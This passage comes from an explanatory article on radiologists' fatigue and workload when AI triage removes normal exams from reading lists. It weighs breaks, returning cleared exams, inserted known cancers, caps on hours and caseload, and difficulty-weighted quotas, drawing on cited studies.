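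The four-month airport study mentioned earlier is more realistic. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) found no overall loss when screeners could work for up to an hour and decide when to stop. But even with this freedom, detection fell during a session if bags came quickly.

Screeners said it became hard to continue after 39 minutes on average, but their preferences varied widely. Differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, pace, time of day and date combined. Breaks at a fixed interval would therefore come too early for some and too late for others.

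In the tomosynthesis experiment by Partridge and colleagues, readers took a break every 40 minutes, typically for 7.6 minutes. The breaks made no difference to accuracy. Their effect on fatigue is unclear, because the percentages given earlier (33% with breaks, 44% without) could be either ratings at the end of the session or increases during it. If they are final ratings, fatigue hardly rose with breaks (from 32%) but rose 20 points without them (from 24%). If they are increases, as one passage in the article suggests, both groups ended up about equally tired, at 65% with breaks and 68% without.

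A similar doubt applies to the blink recordings. The two groups began to differ between the 11th and 20th cases, but at the readers' average speed the first break came only after about 15 cases, so part of the difference may have arisen before anyone had taken a break.

A 7.6-minute break takes up much less working time than the airport rule, which uses a third of it if screeners spend the ten minutes resting. In the German example, where filtering saves 37 minutes per 100 mammograms, one such break would use about a fifth of the time saved.

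Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting breast screening readers work through up to 200 women's mammograms without interruption and choose their own breaks. They found that cancer detection did not fall significantly over that many cases, and that readers recalled more healthy women after a rest. They think the same is most likely to hold in other radiology and pathology work where readers set their own pace, but warn against assuming so.

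There are good reasons for that caution. A mammography reader finishes a case every minute or so and can pause between cases, but someone halfway through a 30-minute colon scan can't stop without losing their place. Readers of quick mammograms also seemed to change mainly their decision threshold, which leaves little for a break to improve. In the laboratory experiment with chest CT scans that scrolled at a fixed speed, readers apparently became worse at telling diseased scans from healthy ones, and rest might help more with that.

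The limit of 200 exams would also allow longer sessions on a filtered list. At the German speeds, 200 ordinary mammograms take two hours and 50 minutes, while 200 of those left after filtering take three hours and 43 minutes. Nobody has shown that readers can safely work that long on harder exams. A department could let readers choose their own breaks but set the upper limit in minutes instead of exams. It would also have to leave slack in the schedule, because readers who must meet a quota by noon aren't really free to choose their breaks.

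### Putting normal exams back

In an opinion article, Nash and colleagues suggest keeping a mixed list, or returning a random selection of the chest X-rays that AI has classified as normal. They hope this would reduce fatigue and help radiologists stay confident about calling an X-ray normal, but they did not test it.

Returning a tenth of the removed exams to the reading list uses up about a tenth of the time saved. The table uses the reading times from the German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It starts with the 43 mammograms that remain from a set of 100, one of them with cancer, and adds back some of the 57 that the software labelled normal.

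| Normal exams returned | Exams on the list | Minutes of reading | Time saved | Cancers per 100 exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 48 | 44% | 2.3 |
| 6 | 49 | 52 | 39% | 2.0 |
| 14 | 57 | 57 | 33% | 1.8 |
| 29 | 72 | 67 | 21% | 1.4 |
| 57 | 100 | 85 | 0% | 1.0 |

The actual time is probably somewhat longer, because the German radiologists could see the normal label. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, chest X-rays on which the software found nothing took 10.8 seconds to read when radiologists could see its result and 13.1 seconds when they couldn't. If hiding the label had the same effect on mammograms, returning 14 exams would take 11 minutes instead of nine.

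A department that returns cleared exams to its readers has to decide whether to hide the software's label. Readers would find a returned exam more restful if they knew the software had cleared it, but reading it would then be poor practice at recognising normal exams. It would also be a poor check on the software, and checking the software is another of Nash and colleagues' reasons for returning exams.

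Returning randomly chosen cleared exams to readers would be a poor check on the software in breast screening. In the earlier illustration, the software cleared 6,400 mammograms, including two that showed cancer. A department would have to reread an average of 3,200 to come across one of the two. That would take about 35 hours at 39 seconds each, and the reader might still miss the cancer. Random returns would be more useful for chest X-rays if the software misses abnormalities more often there.

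The argument about staying familiar with normal exams is also stronger for chest X-rays than for mammograms. On the filtered mammography list, 42 of the 43 women are healthy, so readers still see mostly normal breasts, though fewer plainly normal ones. A hospital's chest X-ray list could be two-thirds abnormal after filtering. Trainees might then see too few normal X-rays to learn from. Nash and colleagues propose special teaching lists for them, or having them give a second opinion on X-rays that the AI has cleared.

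Returning easy exams to readers could reduce fatigue if those exams restore them. If easy exams are only less tiring than harder ones, adding 14 of them makes the session more tiring than stopping after the 43. They could then help only by replacing harder exams that the department would otherwise have added, and a break of the same nine minutes might help more.

### Inserting known cancers

Another proposal is to add exams known to show disease, so that readers don't get used to finding nothing. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Weijia Chen and Piers Howe used simulated images to compare a version of this with the double reading used in Australia.

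In the double-reading condition, 4% of the pictures contained a target. In the other condition, only one person made the initial judgement on each picture, which halved the number of ordinary pictures per person. Chen and Howe filled the freed time with pictures that always contained a target, and told people whether they had found it. The added pictures made up about 42% of the list and raised the overall prevalence to 44%. The participants knew about them, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists about such pictures.

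Chen and Howe ran two experiments with 34 people each, mostly students. In the first, people searching for a faint letter T found more targets when the list included the added pictures, but probably raised more false alarms too. They also took longer to decide that a picture had no target (22.8 seconds against 13.5). The evidence that they got better at telling targets from other objects was weak.

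The second experiment used fuzzy white discs that looked more like tumours. People again found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ (the ability to tell targets from non-targets) did not improve. The article's full title says that inserting known cases "does not improve sensitivity", but it uses "sensitivity" to mean d′. Sensitivity in the usual medical sense, the share of targets found, did rise. Chen and Howe concluded that so many false alarms would be unacceptable and recommended against a clinical trial.

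The experiment tested whether insertions could replace a second reader, so it doesn't show whether they help when everything else stays the same. Chen and Howe describe more encouraging results from studies of cytologists and baggage screeners, in which short bursts of pictures with many targets, shown with feedback, improved d′ and loosened the threshold. But the effect wears off within a few dozen pictures.

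Filtering already raises the prevalence of cancer on the reading list, so adding cancers would shift readers' thresholds further in the direction filtering has moved them, while returning normal exams would shift them back. A department should find out which direction that is before doing either.

Inserted cancers could be more useful for that kind of measurement. The airport tracked detection using fake weapons, which made up about 2% of the images seen by screeners with longer sessions. An English breast screening reader sees about 50 cancers a year among 5,000 mammograms. Inserting known cancers at the airport's rate would add about 110 cases, or around two hours of reading a year at 67 seconds each. After a year, the department could estimate a reader's sensitivity to within seven or eight percentage points, without waiting for missed cancers to cause symptoms. It would need convincing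 earlier images for each inserted case and a way to stop anyone from sending a recall letter for it.

### Capping hours, caseload and speed

Frank Lexa of the American College of Radiology's leadership institute wants national limits on radiologists' work. According to Health Imaging's *‘Time has come’ to impose radiology workload, duty limits*, he proposes shifts of at most ten hours and an hourly limit that depends on the type of case. He points to a Mayo Clinic study in which radiologists went from reading 2.9 images per minute in 1999 to 16.1 in 2010. Lexa expects objections over pay and staffing but argues that limits would reduce burnout and protect patients.

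Other researchers have since called for national guidance on how many exams a radiologist can safely read in a shift. They had analysed 654 reports with errors, many from busy shifts, according to Health Imaging's *Experts call for guidelines limiting interpretations during busy shifts*. As with the teleradiology records, a link between errors and busy shifts can't by itself show where to set a limit.

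The evidence is better for limiting hours than for limiting caseload. In the American records of residents' 12-hour night shifts, major discrepancies roughly doubled in the last two hours, although researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase was due to fatigue. There is no comparable evidence for a safe number of exams per hour.

In RSNA's *Workload And Burnout*, the radiologist Stephen Waite accepts that reading faster must reduce accuracy at some point, but says that researchers lack the data to make rules for everyone. The ACR Bulletin says that radiology has no standard for how long an exam should take, and no valid evidence that fast readers are reckless or slow ones more careful.

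A minimum time per exam would be especially hard to justify, since an expert may recognise an obvious tumour in a fraction of a second but miss a subtle one after several minutes of searching. A minimum per image makes even less sense, because the same CT scan has five times as many images in one-millimetre slices as in five-millimetre ones.

With a minimum reading time of 30 seconds, about half of the remaining readings on the German filtered list would be too short. A reader could also meet that minimum and still spend too little time on a mammogram that needed three minutes.

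Critics also fear that lawyers would treat any official number as proof of negligence. Relias Media's *Guidelines offered to help radiologists avoid lawsuits* describes a woman who sued a radiologist for missing her breast cancer. The woman's lawyer pointed out that the radiologist had read 162 X-rays that day, compared with published averages of 50 to 70, and asked for punitive damages. In a 2020 case over a missed bleed around the brain, a lawyer used keystroke records to argue that a radiologist had spent only half a second on each CT image. The case was settled.

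But neither lawyer needed an official limit. If courts already use averages and keystrokes, a well-founded range could protect a radiologist who stayed within it. The objection is strongest against a made-up number, which the American limit on Pap slides seems to be.

A cap on exams per hour would be out of date once AI removed the easier exams. A cap set at the German radiologists' ordinary pace of 71 mammograms an hour would allow them to read the harder exams almost a third faster than they normally do. A department also can't combine slower reading with shorter shifts unless it hires more people or leaves exams unread.

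### Counting work by difficulty

Parikh and Lexa define workload as the number, size and complexity of the exams a radiologist reads in a given time. Filtering out the easier exams with AI reduces the number but raises the average complexity, so a manager who counts only exams will overestimate how much work this saves.

American payment units also ignore differences in difficulty within each type of exam. To correct this, Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, propose that AI give each exam a complexity score. The score would combine the patient's other illnesses, earlier scans and treatments, how specific the doctor's question is, and what the images show, such as the number of tumours or changes after surgery.

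The simplest way to use such a score would be to weight each exam by its expected reading time. If an average mammogram on the ordinary list counts as 1, exams the software labels normal would count as 0.76 and the others as 1.31. The 43 remaining exams would then count as 56. A radiologist with a quota of 100 would read 76 of the harder exams, which would take the same 85 minutes as 100 exams from the ordinary list.

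That quota keeps reading time the same, but it may not keep fatigue the same. If easy exams are half as tiring per minute as hard ones, as in the previous section's model, reading 60 of the remaining exams would be as tiring as reading the original 100. A quota based on a score that predicts only reading time would then be 16 exams too high.

Estimates of reading time vary, even for common exams. In *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations*, 144 radiologists estimated how long they take to read MRI scans of joints. Their median estimate for a knee was eight minutes, while a working group of the Australian and New Zealand college of radiologists had allowed 16. In seven hours, a radiologist would read about 52 knee scans at the first rate and 26 at the second.

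Hartsock and colleagues did not test their proposed complexity score against reading time or errors. The closest evidence on reading time comes from the chest X-ray study mentioned above, which timed 11 radiologists on 18,680 ordinary chest X-rays and found that they took longer when the software gave a higher abnormality score. They took 40% longer on X-rays with a detected abnormality than on the others when they couldn't see the AI's results, and 72% longer when they could, mainly because they read the normal ones faster. A department would therefore have to recalculate its weights whenever it changed what the software displayed.

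An abnormality score also doesn't measure how difficult an exam is to read. A large collection of fluid around a lung should score high, although any radiologist can see it, while a faint nodule might score low and take much longer to judge. The software's uncertainty may be a better guide to difficulty. In the Dutch mammography simulation, radiologists made more mistakes on exams where the software's uncertainty was high, but the researchers did not use this to divide up the radiologists' work.
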